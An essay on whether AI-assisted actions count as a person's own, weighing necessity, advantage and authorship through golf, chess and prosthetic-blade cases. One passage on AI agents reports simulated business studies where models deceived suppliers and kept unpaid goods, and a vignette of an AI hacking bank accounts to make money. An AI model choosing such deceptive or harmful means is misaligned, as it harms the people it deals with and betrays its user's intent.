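# When AI assistance still counts as the human's own action

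## Doing something oneself, with a tool, or through someone else

An assisted action is one that a person carries out with the help of a tool, another person or a machine. The help can be slight or almost total. Someone who wants to turn down an invitation can write a letter by hand, type it, dictate it word by word to a secretary, or tell the secretary to "decline politely" and sign whatever comes back. The person signs the letter in every case, but in the last one most people would say that the secretary wrote it. AI systems now give help at every level. Some turn speech into text, some suggest the next sentence, and some carry out the whole task from a short instruction. It is often unclear at what point the action stops being the human's own.

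### Attribution, accountability and credit

The question "whose action was it?" is difficult partly because it can be about attribution, accountability, or credit. Attribution means treating an action as a particular person's own doing. Accountability means having to answer for an action or its results, and it can fall on someone who did not perform the action. Credit means recognizing that a good result shows the person's own ability or effort.

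Suppose a minister reads out a speech that a staff member wrote, and the speech contains a promise to build a hospital. The minister, not the staff member, makes that promise. The credit for the elegant prose belongs to the staff member, whose ability it shows. If the staff member copied a paragraph from somebody else's speech, the minister has to answer for it in parliament, even though the staff member did the copying and the minister may not have known about it.

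The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces a related distinction, between attributability and accountability, to a debate between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. On Watson's view, behaviour is attributable to a person when it issues from what that person values. Holding the person accountable also involves demands and possible penalties, which raise questions of fairness. Someone who grew up in squalid circumstances may act entirely from his own values and still have a claim to milder blame. Others, including T. M. Scanlon, hold that people are accountable for conduct so long as it reflects their judgments. This dispute is about whether conduct can be attributable to someone without that person being accountable for it. In the case of the copied paragraph, the minister is accountable for something the minister did not do, which is the more familiar situation when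 people act through others.

Causing an outcome is also different from being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but it is doubtful that she deserves blame for it. Similarly, anyone who types an instruction into an AI system is among the causes of whatever follows, but that alone doesn't show that they are to blame for it.

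Credit also tends to be harder to earn than blame. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the text and images that people produce with AI. Its core thesis, as a co-author quotes it on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2023), is that a person can be responsible for a bad outcome she never intended if she was reckless or negligent, but she needs to contribute some effort or talent to earn credit for a good one. A student who hands in an AI-written essay without reading it could therefore deserve blame for a false statement in it but no credit for a fine argument.

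### Four questions to ask of an assisted action

"She used AI" covers too many arrangements to settle any of this. Four narrower questions get further:

- Who set the goal?
- Who chose the means?
- Who executed the steps?
- Who could notice and stop an error?

Execution means carrying out the steps of an action, as opposed to choosing its goal or means. The distinction between goal and means is a matter of degree because it depends on how finely one describes the action. For example, buying a kettle is the shopper's goal, but it is also a means to making a cup of tea.

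The questions become pressing with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using software or websites, with little step-by-step direction. This is a working definition, because the field has no standard one, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. They quote OpenAI's description, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, under which a language model directs its own process and keeps control over how it does the task. OpenAI's description emphasizes whom the task is done for, while Anthropic's emphasizes who decides how to do it. An agent can meet both descriptions, which is why it is easy to argue about whose action the result was.

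The table applies the four questions to cases in which the AI's part grows.

| Case | Goal | Means | Execution | Who could stop an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation software | Speaker | Speaker, down to the word | Software types | Speaker, who sees the text appear |
| Accepted text suggestion | Writer | Software proposes, writer picks | Software inserts, writer sends | Writer, before sending |
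| AI agent with the order to buy a named item | User | User names the item; agent picks the seller and the delivery | Agent | User, if the agent pauses before paying |
| AI agent with the order "make money" | User, in outline | Agent | Agent | User, if she is watching and can recognise the error |

There is little doubt that dictating a message is the speaker's own action. She picks every word, and if "fifteen" comes out as "fifty", she can see the mistake on the screen and correct it. Text suggestions, such as the "Sounds great, see you then!" that an email program offers under a message, are a less clear case. The software writes the options and the writer picks from a short list, so she has some choice of means, but not much. She still has a good chance of catching an error before sending the message, provided she reads it.

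When the user names the item, she fixes what matters most to her and leaves the rest open. If the agent buys the right kettle from a dubious seller, or adds a warranty, she may not find out until she sees her bank statement. Much depends on whether the agent stops to ask. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, from operator to observer. A "collaborator" can take over the agent's work at any point. An "approver" hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. The paper lists as an open problem how to keep these approvals meaningful, since a user who clicks "yes" to everything can still stop an error but no longer notices errors. Users can also misjudge their own part. In a study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent describe, some users misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to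 give any instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

Someone who tells an agent to "make money" leaves it to decide nearly everything except the goal. The agent is then a delegate, meaning someone or something that chooses the means to a goal another has set. (The agent buying the kettle is also a delegate, within much narrower limits.) Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes a test in which the research group Andon Labs gave three leading models $1,000 for each of 15 businesses, along with bank accounts, debit cards and web browsers, and allowed no human help. All 15 businesses lost money. The page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* includes Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. Andon Labs set the goal and some limits on the means, such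 as a ban on cold outreach, but the models came up with the business ideas themselves.

A delegate can also pick means that the user would have refused. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model had $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it could. All three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, used fake price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated agent-run businesses and found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the available ways to recover them are often harmful. Both studies used simulations, and the deceived suppliers were not real businesses, but the results show that an innocent goal doesn't stop an agent from choosing harmful means.

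Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge such a case. In their story a user named Henry Brown asks a powerful AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated each party's blame, and its causal part in the losses, from 0 to 100. Three groups read three versions:

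| Who chose what | Mean blame, user | Mean blame, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown sets the goal and orders the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Brown sets the goal, the AI decides on hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI comes up with both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Blame shifted greatly when a different party chose the means, but hardly at all when a different party set the goal. Ratings of cause followed the same pattern.

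Some of the extra blame Brown receives when he orders the hacking may come from his plainly criminal intent, or from the label "a malicious user", which only that version uses. Even in that version, the AI finds the security flaws and gets round the bank's protections by itself, so Brown chooses the means only in broad terms. Participants rated cause and blame, which is different from judging whose act the hacking was.

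Participants also considered more than who chose the means. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the full order and a human carried out the hacking, participants still blamed the human more than the AI (about 87 versus 57). One explanation the researchers offer is that people see a human as freer than an AI system to deviate from instructions. If so, participants gave heavy weight to the person's chance to refuse and so stop the harm, even though the AI had chosen both the goal and the means.

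### Two chess players

The person who physically does something may not be the one whose action it is. Chess is a good test case because one person can easily choose a move while another moves the piece.

Ines is a chess player who cannot use her hands. She studies the board, decides to move her knight to f3, and tells an assistant, who moves it for her. Paul moves his own pieces, but a chess program that plays much better than he does dictates every move to him through a hidden earpiece. Both players want to win, but Ines chooses the means herself, while Paul only carries out the program's choices. Ines can also notice if the assistant puts the knight on the wrong square. Paul could refuse a move, but he is not a strong enough player to tell a bad move from a good one he doesn't understand.

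Under the Laws of Chess of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2022), carrying out a move does not settle whose move it is, so Paul is not playing chess merely because he moves the pieces. The rules on handling the pieces are strict. A player must make each move with one hand only, press the clock with that same hand, and move a piece that she has deliberately touched if it has a legal move. Yet if a player is unable to move the pieces, an assistant acceptable to the arbiter may move them for her. A blind player's assistant may also announce the moves, keep the score and start the opponent's clock, but may tell the player how much time has gone only if the player asks. Under FIDE's guidelines for events with disabled players, assistants should have "a minimum knowledge of chess", which is enough because they do not have to think about the position. FIDE does forbid all players to use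 "sources of information or advice" during play, such as the one in Paul's ear.

The reason is the tested skill, the ability that a contest or an exam exists to measure. In chess, that skill is choosing moves. An archer who told an assistant where to aim would be in a different position from Ines, because a steady hand is a large part of what archery tests. Who carries out an action can therefore matter a great deal, but it does not by itself determine whether the action counts as someone's own.

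Paul's cheating was still his own act. He planned it, carried it out, and loses the game if the arbiter finds the device, so the cheating is attributable to him and he is accountable for it. He deserves no credit for the moves, because he did not find them. Whether "his move" was his own therefore depends on whether one means putting a knight on f3 or discovering that it belonged there. This distinction is less helpful outside contests. Buying a kettle, for example, tests no skill, but someone may still need to know whether the purchase was the user's act.

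### Three criteria and an open question

Those who have ruled on assistance have mostly used three criteria. Necessity is whether the person could take part at all without the help, which was at issue when a golfer with a leg disorder asked to ride in a cart. Advantage is whether the help does more than make up for what the person lacks, the question in the dispute over running blades. Authorship is whether the content of the result came from the person or the helper.

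Ines does well on all three criteria and Paul does badly on all three, so comparing them cannot show which criteria matter. A player with healthy hands might simply prefer to have an assistant move her pieces. An arbiter would have good reason to refuse this unnecessary help, but that doesn't settle whether the moves would be any less hers. Another person might need help that also makes her better than she would have been without any impairment. One could say that she performed the action with an unfair aid, or that the aid had begun to perform it for her. Philosophical theories of action differ on when a person is acting with a tool and when something else is acting in her place. It is unclear whether necessity, advantage and authorship all bear on whose act it was, or whether some of them bear only on whether to allow the help.

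## Necessity: help without which a person could not take part

The best-known legal ruling on necessity is *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Casey Martin* (2001), in which the U.S. Supreme Court decided by seven votes to two that Casey Martin, an American golfer with a disabled leg, could ride a cart between shots in professional tournaments where the other players had to walk. Martin had gone to court in 1997 after the organiser, PGA Tour, Inc., refused to let him ride. The judges argued mostly about whether PGA Tour had to permit the cart, which is a different question from whether a golfer who rides is still playing his own round.

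### Casey Martin and the walking rule

Martin was born with Klippel-Trenaunay-Weber syndrome, a circulatory disorder that kept blood from draining properly out of his right leg. In *Martin v. PGA Tour, Inc*, Coffin (1998), the magistrate judge who tried the case, wrote that the leg was about half the size of the other one, and that it swelled and changed colour when Martin stood up without his support stockings. Walking put him at risk of haemorrhage, blood clots and a broken shinbone. Coffin wrote that Martin could do everything well in golf except walk to and from his shots.

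The general Rules of Golf do not forbid carts. The walking rule came from PGA Tour's own conditions of competition, and it had exceptions. Players aged 50 and over could ride on the senior tour, and so could anyone in the first two stages of the "Q-School", the three-stage qualifying tournament through which most players earned their place. Martin rode in both. When he asked to ride in the third, PGA Tour would not look at his medical records. It maintained that walking was a substantive rule, and that waiving it for anyone, for any reason, would change the competition.

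The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires businesses that serve the public to make "reasonable modifications" to their policies where these are "necessary" to give disabled people access. A business can refuse if it shows that the change "would fundamentally alter the nature" of what it offers. A fundamental alteration, in other words, is a change that would make the activity a different one, and the burden of proving it falls on the organiser. (The two dissenting judges also thought that this part of the Act protects only customers, and that a professional golfer is not a customer of the tournament he plays in. The majority replied that entrants to the Q-School pay $3,000 for the chance to compete.)

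At the trial, PGA Tour relied on testimony from the golfers Arnold Palmer, Jack Nicklaus and Ken Venturi. They said that fatigue can decide a tournament, but none of them gave an opinion on whether a cart would put Martin ahead. An expert on fatigue calculated that walking the course, about five miles, uses some 500 calories over five hours, with many chances to rest. The trial judge accepted this and found that walking the course is not significantly tiring in normal circumstances. Even with a cart, Martin had to walk about a mile and a quarter per round to get to his ball and back. The judge found that coping with his disability tired him more than walking the whole course tired the others. These findings mattered later because PGA Tour did not contest the comparison when the case reached the Supreme Court.

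### The majority's reasoning

The Supreme Court never had to work out a test for necessity, because the PGA Tour conceded that the cart was a reasonable modification and that Martin could not play without it. The Court did say that a cart might be reasonable but not necessary for players whose ailments make walking "uncomfortable or difficult, but not beyond their capacity", so Martin's victory would not help them.

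The remaining question was whether a change would fundamentally alter the game. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, said this could happen in two ways. A change might affect an aspect of the game so essential that the change would be unacceptable even if it applied to everyone, such as widening the hole from three inches to six. Or a change to a peripheral rule might give the disabled player an advantage over the others as well as access, and so alter the competition.

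On the first, Stevens held that the essence of golf is shot-making, or using clubs to get a ball from the tee into a distant hole in as few strokes as possible. He cited the earliest recorded rules, from 1744, and the many events, including some of PGA Tour's own, in which golfers could ride. He therefore concluded that walking was peripheral.

On the second point, PGA Tour argued that top-level sport can compare players only if they all follow identical rules, so no rule that might affect the outcome can be waived for anyone. Stevens pointed out that players never compete under identical conditions anyway, since the wind can rise for the leader and drop for his closest pursuer. His main answer was that the Act requires the organiser to consider what a particular modification would do for the particular person. If the walking rule is meant to tire the players, and Martin is more tired with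 a cart than they are on foot, then letting him ride does not defeat the rule's purpose.

I think a reader can reject the claim about the essence of golf and still accept this last step, because it grants PGA Tour most of what it wanted.

In *PGA Tour v. Martin*, the Court accepted that fatigue may be part of what a tournament tests, but found that Martin faces it too. According to the historian Reft, in *Library of Congress Sources on PGA Tour v. Martin*, Justice Kennedy doubted this point and wrote to Justice Stevens that counting Martin's exhaustion risked "mixing apples and oranges", and that the argument might lead to head starts for runners. Stevens replied that nobody needs a head start to take part in a race, and that the length of a race is fundamental to it.

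The reply answers the objection about head starts well, because it separates getting into a contest from having a better chance of winning it. It answers the apples-and-oranges objection less well. If a tournament is meant to show who can still swing well after a five-mile walk, a player worn out by a painful leg has passed a different test, though quite possibly a harder one. Kennedy joined the opinion after Stevens agreed to add a footnote separating three questions: whether a change is reasonable, whether the person needs it, and whether it would fundamentally alter the competition.

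### Scalia's objection that the rules of games are arbitrary

Justice Scalia argued in dissent that a court cannot sort the rules of a game into essential and inessential ones. Something is ordinarily called essential when some object cannot be achieved without it. A game has no object except amusement, he reasoned, so none of its rules can be essential in that sense. Golf courses have eighteen holes and basketball hoops are ten feet high because of tradition and because the ruling body insists. Spectators who dislike the PGA Tour's walking rule can stop watching, but in his view a judge has no basis for overruling the Tour if it considers walking essential.

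Scalia accepted that enough changes would turn golf into something else, such as making players dribble a large ball and put it through a hoop. But a slightly wider hole would not change the game nearly that much, so he argued that the majority must have had some other test in mind. He also thought it a close question whether PGA Tour *ought* to let Martin ride, but he objected to judges deciding it.

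The majority based its answer on the statute. If every rule is essential as soon as the organiser calls it so, the word "fundamentally" adds almost nothing. Congress exempted private clubs and religious organisations from this part of the Act, but not sport. Dorf on Law's *The NBA In-Season Tournament, Platonic Golf, and the Constitutional Right* (2023) illustrates the danger with a chess league that holds its tournaments upstairs in buildings without lifts. On Scalia's view, the league could exclude a grandmaster in a wheelchair by adding a rule that competitors must first climb the stairs.

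This is a convincing answer about what the law requires, but it does not refute Scalia's premise about games. The philosopher Michael Sandel (2010) challenges that premise in *The lost art of democratic debate*. He argues that sports fans believe the rules exist to bring out abilities worth admiring, and would not care who won if they thought the rules merely arbitrary. He adds that if fairness were all that mattered, the PGA Tour could have let everyone ride in a cart. He suspects that the great golfers would have hated that even more than an exception for Martin, because they wanted recognition as athletes.

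If Sandel is right, a game has an object beyond amusement, which is to display some ability, and a rule can be more or less important to displaying it. Someone still has to say which ability. The PGA Tour could claim to test shot-making by tired people, much as the biathlon tests shooting by people who have just been skiing hard, and the skiing is clearly essential to the biathlon. Dorf on Law reports hearing this comparison from lawyers who play golf, but expresses doubt about it. The PGA Tour's own conduct is also evidence against it, since an organiser that cared greatly about stamina would probably not let players ride in carts during two of the three qualifying stages.

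Scalia anticipated this, warning that sports bodies would learn from the case to write the same rules for every level and never grant an exception voluntarily. He also predicted many lawsuits, but he seems to have been wrong about that, since Reft found only one later player, John Daly in 2019, who used the decision to ask for a cart. The lack of lawsuits is little evidence against the first warning, because an organisation that quietly became stricter would not appear in the court records.

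### The contrary ruling in *Olinger*

The day after one federal appeals court ruled for Martin in 2000, another, the Seventh Circuit, ruled against a golfer in much the same position. Ford Olinger had a degenerative condition that made walking very hard, and he wanted to use a cart while trying to qualify for the U.S. Open, which is run by a separate body, the United States Golf Association. In *Olinger v. United States Golf Association*, Judge Evans (2000) agreed with the trial court that carts would remove stamina from the qualities the Open is designed to test.

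Evans relied heavily on Ken Venturi's memories of winning the Open in 1964. Venturi walked 36 holes on the last day, in heat near 100 degrees Fahrenheit and against his doctor's advice, and finished on the verge of collapse. His story shows how hard golf can be on a terrible day, which is compatible with the finding in Martin's case that the walk is not very tiring on a normal one. The evidence on what players do when they have the choice is also mixed. The Supreme Court noted that most players in PGA Tour's events walked even when they could ride, while Evans said about 75 percent rode in the Association's two senior amateur championships.

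The second reason for refusing Olinger was the administrative burden of becoming expert at telling whether an applicant "truly needs, or merely wants, or could use but does not need" a cart. Evans thought this too much to ask of the Association. The Supreme Court disagreed in Martin's case, observing that such requests were rare and that the Act is not limited to those that are easy to evaluate.

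On 4 June 2001, six days after deciding for Martin, the Supreme Court set aside the judgment in *Olinger* and told the appeals court to reconsider the case. Both sides then asked for the case to go back to the trial court, and the appeals judges sent it there without deciding whether Olinger should have his cart (*Olinger v. United States Golf Ass'n*, 7th Cir. 2001). Kennedy had worried about the conflict while the Martin opinion was still in draft. In a letter that Reft quotes, he asked Stevens whether the result would "become dependent on which case we hear". It was a fair question, since the two trial courts had reached opposite conclusions about how much stamina matters in golf.

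### Does needing the help make the act one's own?

Nobody in these cases disputed that the player hit the ball. Finding out whether necessity affects attribution requires cases where a person needs the help but doesn't do their own part, or does their own part without needing the help.

Suppose a brain injury has left Ravi unable to keep a chess position in mind, so he can enter a tournament only if a program chooses all his moves. He needs this help as badly as Martin needed the cart, and he doesn't use it out of laziness, but the program is playing the games. A Los Angeles Times (2001) report on the ruling mentions a deaf Olympic swimmer who could not hear the starting gun and relied on a flashing light. The swimmer also needed help but, unlike Ravi, still did what the contest is about.

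The same can happen when no skill is being tested. An AI agent might order groceries every week for a man with advanced dementia, based on its own estimate of what he will eat. He might go hungry without it, but he has chosen neither the goal nor the means, and his need for the groceries does not make the agent's choices his.

Ravi's program doesn't seem necessary for him to take part in chess, because he still isn't taking part if the program chooses the moves. But this makes necessity useless as a test of attribution, since we can't tell whether help enables someone to take part until we know which portion of the activity has to be the person's own. Disability law largely addresses this by asking whether an accommodation would fundamentally alter the activity. A tournament could refuse Ravi's program, however great his need, because choosing moves is the skill that chess tests.

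An action can still be a person's own when they did not need the help they used. A healthy golfer could ride in a cart through the first two stages of the Q-School, and his score counted like anyone else's. The golf association's handicap system, which rates the ability of millions of amateurs, also does not take into account whether they walk or ride. Similarly, an email is still the sender's own if she could have typed it but dictated it because she was cooking.

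Need may have some bearing on credit, since people tend to admire a player who overcomes an obstacle and think less of one who avoids an effort he could have made. But Martin earns extra admiration for the difficulty of playing in pain, and he would deserve that with or without a cart. A man who takes the lift because he cannot manage the stairs has a much better excuse than one who takes it because he is tired, although neither has climbed the stairs.

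Need can also affect attribution indirectly, through control. Martin could see where his cart was going, but a blind person who relies on an AI system to read out a medicine label may have no way to notice that it has misread the dose. The need for help and the inability to check come from the same impairment, but the inability to check is what weakens the person's control over the action. A sighted person who never looks at the label gives up the same control without needing the help.

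### Who decides, and how much need is enough?

If necessity is mainly a criterion for permission, someone has to decide whether it is met. In Martin's case, his doctor testified that a cart was medically necessary, and PGA Tour did not dispute the need. Kennedy's draft opinion, as Reft describes it, pointed to a sensible division of labour, since a golf organisation knows which rules are integral to golf but has no expertise in disability. Doctors can say what a person is unable to do, organisers can say what the event is for, and a court can check both, which matters because organisers have an interest in calling their rules indispensable. Coffin cited an earlier decision for the point that calling a rule necessary does not make it so, and the same caution applies to a competitor who calls a cart necessary.

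Most people who use an AI tool never have to show that they need it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint to the gas company does not submit medical records, and it would be strange if she had to. Need matters when someone else, such as an employer, an examiner or a contest organiser, has a reason to restrict the tool.

Even then, need is usually a matter of degree. "How disabled do you have to be?" Venturi asked in the Los Angeles Times' *This Puts the Cart Before the Course*, naming two often-injured golfers whom a cart would also help. Martin's need for a cart grew gradually. He used to walk whole courses, at times in extreme pain, and turned down a cart. Later he could no longer walk 18 holes, though he could still walk a mile and a quarter. Saying that he "could not" walk the course was partly a judgment about how much pain and danger a golfer should have to accept.

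With AI tools the scale has even fewer natural dividing points. A writer with dyslexia might need four hours for a page that takes her forty minutes with an AI editor. She cannot do without the editor if the page is due in an hour, but it is only a convenience if the page is due next week. Exam boards face this problem when they decide on extra time. The need depends on the terms of the activity as well as on the person, and those terms can change. If most translators start using AI and clients come to expect their documents the same day, a translator who works unaided may lose all her customers. By Stevens's distinction, AI would give her something like a head start, since she can still translate without it, but she is not taking part in the trade if nobody hires her.

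An organiser can handle this vagueness by setting a threshold, asking for evidence and accepting that some borderline cases will be decided wrongly, as with any eligibility rule. People who complain that bans on AI shut out disabled writers are objecting to where such thresholds lie. But a threshold of need cannot settle attribution. Suppose two people give a chatbot the same one-line instruction and send the same letter unread, and only one of them has a condition that prevents her from writing it herself. She has the stronger claim to be allowed the help, but both contributed equally to the letter.

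## Advantage: help that does more than compensate

A device that a person needs may still give them more ability than their impairment took away. Double amputees need running blades to sprint, but since they began using them, people in athletics have argued about whether the blades merely make up for the missing legs or work better than legs would. The blades are J-shaped carbon-fibre springs worn in place of the lower leg and foot. They have no motor, so they can only return energy that the runner has put into them.

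### Oscar Pistorius and the phases of a race

In 2007 the IAAF, athletics' world governing body (now World Athletics), banned devices with springs or wheels that give the user an advantage over athletes without them. It then asked Gert-Peter Brüggemann, a biomechanist in Cologne, to test Oscar Pistorius, a South African 400-metre runner with no lower legs. Brüggemann compared him with five non-disabled runners of about the same standard and found that Pistorius used about 25 percent less energy than they did at the same sprinting speed. He also found that Pistorius's prosthetic blades lost much less energy at each step than a human ankle does. The IAAF barred Pistorius in January 2008, and he appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a tribunal that settles disputes between athletes and sports bodies.

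In *Pistorius v. IAAF* (2008), the three arbitrators unanimously let Pistorius run. Brüggemann had tested him only in a straight line and after he had got up to speed, because that was what the IAAF had asked for. The test left out the start and the acceleration, where a runner without ankles or calf muscles is slow. If a runner loses a second at the start and gains back half a second later, he finishes half a second behind, and it would be odd to call that an advantage. The arbitrators therefore asked whether the blades gave Pistorius an overall net advantage, meaning that their benefits outweighed their drawbacks over the whole race. The IAAF had not shown that they did. The ruling covered only Pistorius and the blades he used at the time, which he also wore at the 2012 London Olympics.

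### The tests on Blake Leeper

Blake Leeper, an American sprinter born without most of his calf muscles, shin bones and feet, ran 400 metres in 44.42 seconds in Prague in June 2018. That time would have placed him third in the previous year's world championship final, but the IAAF refused to count it. Since 2015 its rules had forbidden any mechanical aid "unless the athlete can establish on the balance of probabilities" that it gives him no "overall competitive advantage over an athlete not using such aid". *Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport's award, describes at length how he tried to establish this.

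Alena Grabowski and two colleagues tested him over six days in August 2018 at the University of Colorado Boulder. His top speed on a treadmill, 11.4 metres per second, was close to that of elite sprinters with legs, and he tired at the same rate as they did when sprinting. At slow speeds he used about a fifth less oxygen than non-disabled 400-metre runners, though his peak oxygen uptake also seemed to be lower. He was far slower out of the blocks, and the researchers estimated that this added 1.41 seconds to his first 100 metres. They estimated that the bends would add another 0.40 seconds in the inside lane, and concluded that with biological legs he could in theory run the race 1.81 seconds faster.

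Taken literally, this would have made his Prague time 42.61 seconds, faster than the world record of 43.03. The researchers warned that no published model reliably predicts a 400-metre time, and that their calculation assumed the parts of a race do not affect one another. The IAAF's review group pointed out that the same method predicted 12.45 seconds for Leeper over 100 metres, while his actual best was 10.91. Grabowski's group replied that laboratory predictions come out slow for everyone, noting that the method's predictions were also 0.75 seconds too slow for the sprinters with biological legs. But the error for Leeper was about twice as large.

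The figure of 1.81 seconds is also weak because it combines the start of a runner with legs and the top speed of a runner on blades. If the blades raise Leeper's top speed, he would have had to give up some of that speed to get the better start.

The researchers also compared his Prague race with the average of the 2017 world finalists:

| Part of the race | Leeper (seconds) | Finalists (seconds) |
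|---|---|---|
| First 100 m | 11.92 | 11.01 |
| Second 100 m | 10.32 | 10.07 |
| Third 100 m | 10.84 | 11.02 |
| Last 100 m | 11.32 | 12.57 |

Leeper lost 1.16 seconds to the finalists in the first half and gained 1.43 in the second. Grabowski's group thought different pacing might explain his fast finish. A scientist who tested only one half would find either a severe handicap or a large advantage, so the demand in *Pistorius* to look at the whole race seems right. But the whole race shows only that Leeper was slightly faster than these men on average, not how much of his speed came from the blades.

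### Who has to prove the advantage?

Leeper asked the IAAF in August 2018 which tests it wanted and what results would satisfy it. The IAAF replied in April 2019 that it had no specific tests or benchmarks and that he could send whatever evidence he thought appropriate. Grabowski's group later complained that nobody could meet the review group's standard without testing an elite runner before and after amputation, with an identical twin for comparison.

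At the hearing, Leeper's lawyers relied on *Pistorius*, where the IAAF had accepted that it bore the burden of proof. The arbitrators there wrote that banning a passive blade without convincing proof "flies in the face of both legal principle and common sense". Leeper added that runners with legs do not have to prove anything about their bodies before a race, and that most disabled athletes could not afford such tests.

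The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2020) agreed with him on this point and held the rule invalid insofar as it put the burden of proof on the athlete. World Athletics (2020) acknowledged the findings that its rules affect disabled athletes more than others, and that making the athlete disprove an unfair advantage was neither necessary nor proportionate.

When a case is judged on the balance of probabilities, the burden of proof decides it only if the evidence is evenly matched or missing. That could happen often with running blades, because nobody can observe how fast an amputee would have run on intact legs. In Leeper's case, the arbitrators put the burden on World Athletics and still found against him, so they did not think the evidence was evenly matched.

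### Why Leeper still lost

The arbitrators accepted that the rule had the legitimate purpose of admitting aids that compensate for a disability and keeping out aids that "do more than compensate". They found that Leeper's racing height of 189.2 cm was several inches taller than he could have been with intact legs, and that the extra height gave him an overall advantage over 400 metres.

The experts disagreed about how much height affects speed. The IAAF's side argued that Leeper would be eight seconds slower on legs of 92 cm instead of 107 cm, which would make him slower than many good club runners. Grabowski's group called this "an overly simplistic guess" and cited their own tests of five double amputees, whose top speed did not improve on taller blades. Most of those runners changed height by only two centimetres, so the tests are weak evidence about a difference of fifteen. Leeper's coach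 agreed under questioning that, other things being equal, a taller 400-metre runner is faster.

Leeper then applied to run on shorter blades that gave him a height of 185.42 cm. A World Athletics (2021) panel refused in April 2021, and in June the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2021) dismissed his second appeal. Both decisions relied on a formula from Paralympic sport called Maximum Allowable Standing Height, or MASH, which estimates how tall a double amputee would naturally be. The formula takes a weighted sum of the athlete's sitting height and the lengths of the thigh, upper arm and forearm, then adds 1.91 cm to allow for normal variation. For Leeper it gave 174.44 cm, so even the new blades made him about 11 cm too tall.

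Leeper, who is Black, objected that the formula came from measurements of white athletes and could not be sound until someone had validated it on Black athletes of African descent. The arbitrators answered that researchers had checked it on small groups in Japan and Australia. Those checks assumed that bodily proportions vary mainly with geographic distance and not with race, and neither side had produced evidence against this assumption. The limited evidence on Black athletes did not cast doubt on the formula. But the experts agreed that a check on Black athletes would be desirable, and the arbitrators strongly encouraged World Athletics to do one.

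This answer is hard to reconcile with the first ruling, because World Athletics was supposed to prove its case yet could rely on a formula that nobody had properly tested on people like Leeper. The objection matters less in his case because the formula would have to be wrong by almost six times its own allowance before the new blades became acceptable. A bias of two or three centimetres wouldn't have changed his result, but it could wrongly exclude a runner close to the limit.

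The formula has also changed, which is another reason for caution. Leeper testified that he had raced at 189.2 cm since 2011, and that this was his MASH when he adopted it. The revised formula of 2018 lowered his supposed natural maximum by almost 15 cm, although his body had not changed. As Grabowski argued, nobody knows how tall Leeper would have been with biological legs.

### Compared with whom?

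In December 2020 World Athletics deleted the words in its *Technical Rules* that put the burden of proof on the athlete. The amended sentence still forbids a mechanical aid unless it probably gives no overall advantage "over an athlete not using such aid", but it doesn't specify who has to prove this. That is covered by separate regulations from March 2022, which World Athletics' *Book of Rules* still listed in July 2026. Under the Spanish edition, *Normativa de Ayudas Mecánicas* (2022), the athlete must apply for permission, but if World Athletics refuses, it has to prove the advantage. Double amputees who run at or below their maximum allowable standing height (MASH) are presumed to have no advantage, though World Athletics can try to rebut this.

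The phrase "an athlete not using such aid" could refer to almost anyone. The regulations compare the athlete's result, given the disability and the aid, to the result the same athlete would have achieved with neither. By contrast, when the U.S. Supreme Court let Casey Martin ride in a golf cart, it compared his fatigue to that of his actual rivals.

Whether help counts as an advantage can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose Tomas, a double amputee, runs 400 metres in 46 seconds on his blades. Experts estimate that he would take 47 seconds if he had been born with legs. A typical rival takes 45 seconds. Tomas takes 80 seconds on his everyday artificial legs.

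| Baseline | Comparison time | What follows for Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| His own body, had it been intact | 47 s | He is a second too fast and needs shorter blades |
| A typical rival | 45 s | He is a second slower and may race as he is |
| Tomas without the blades | 80 s | He is 34 seconds faster, so the blades are banned |

Comparing Tomas with himself unaided is a good way to tell whether the blades are useful, but it can't tell us whether they are fair, because any useful aid would make him perform better than he does without it and so fail the test.

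The typical rival is an easier baseline to defend, since rivals are the people who stand to lose, but it doesn't separate the quality of the blades from the quality of the runner. If Tomas trains hard and gets down to 44.8 seconds on the same blades, by this standard he now has an advantage and has to stop using them. Leeper suspected the IAAF of something similar, because it enforced the rule against him only after he had become fast enough for the Olympics. The same baseline would let a mediocre runner use vastly overpowered blades as long as he kept losing.

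The intact body is the best of these baselines for deciding whether an aid does more than compensate, but it depends on the 47 seconds, which nobody can measure. World Athletics mostly avoids estimating that time by limiting the height of the blades. This works only because height is easy to measure and the rest of the body gives some indication of the right height.

### Golf's rule on equipment

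Rule 4.3 of the Rules of Golf instead bars players from gaining a potential advantage from equipment that artificially removes or reduces the need for "a skill or judgment that is essential to the challenge of the game". A golfer may therefore measure the distance to the hole with a laser but may not use a device that recommends a club.

A referee can apply this rule without estimating what anyone would have scored. A device that recommends a club is illegal even for a player who would have chosen the same club anyway. Medical equipment is exempt if the organisers decide that it gives the player no unfair advantage over the others, so they still have to compare the players who most need help with their rivals.

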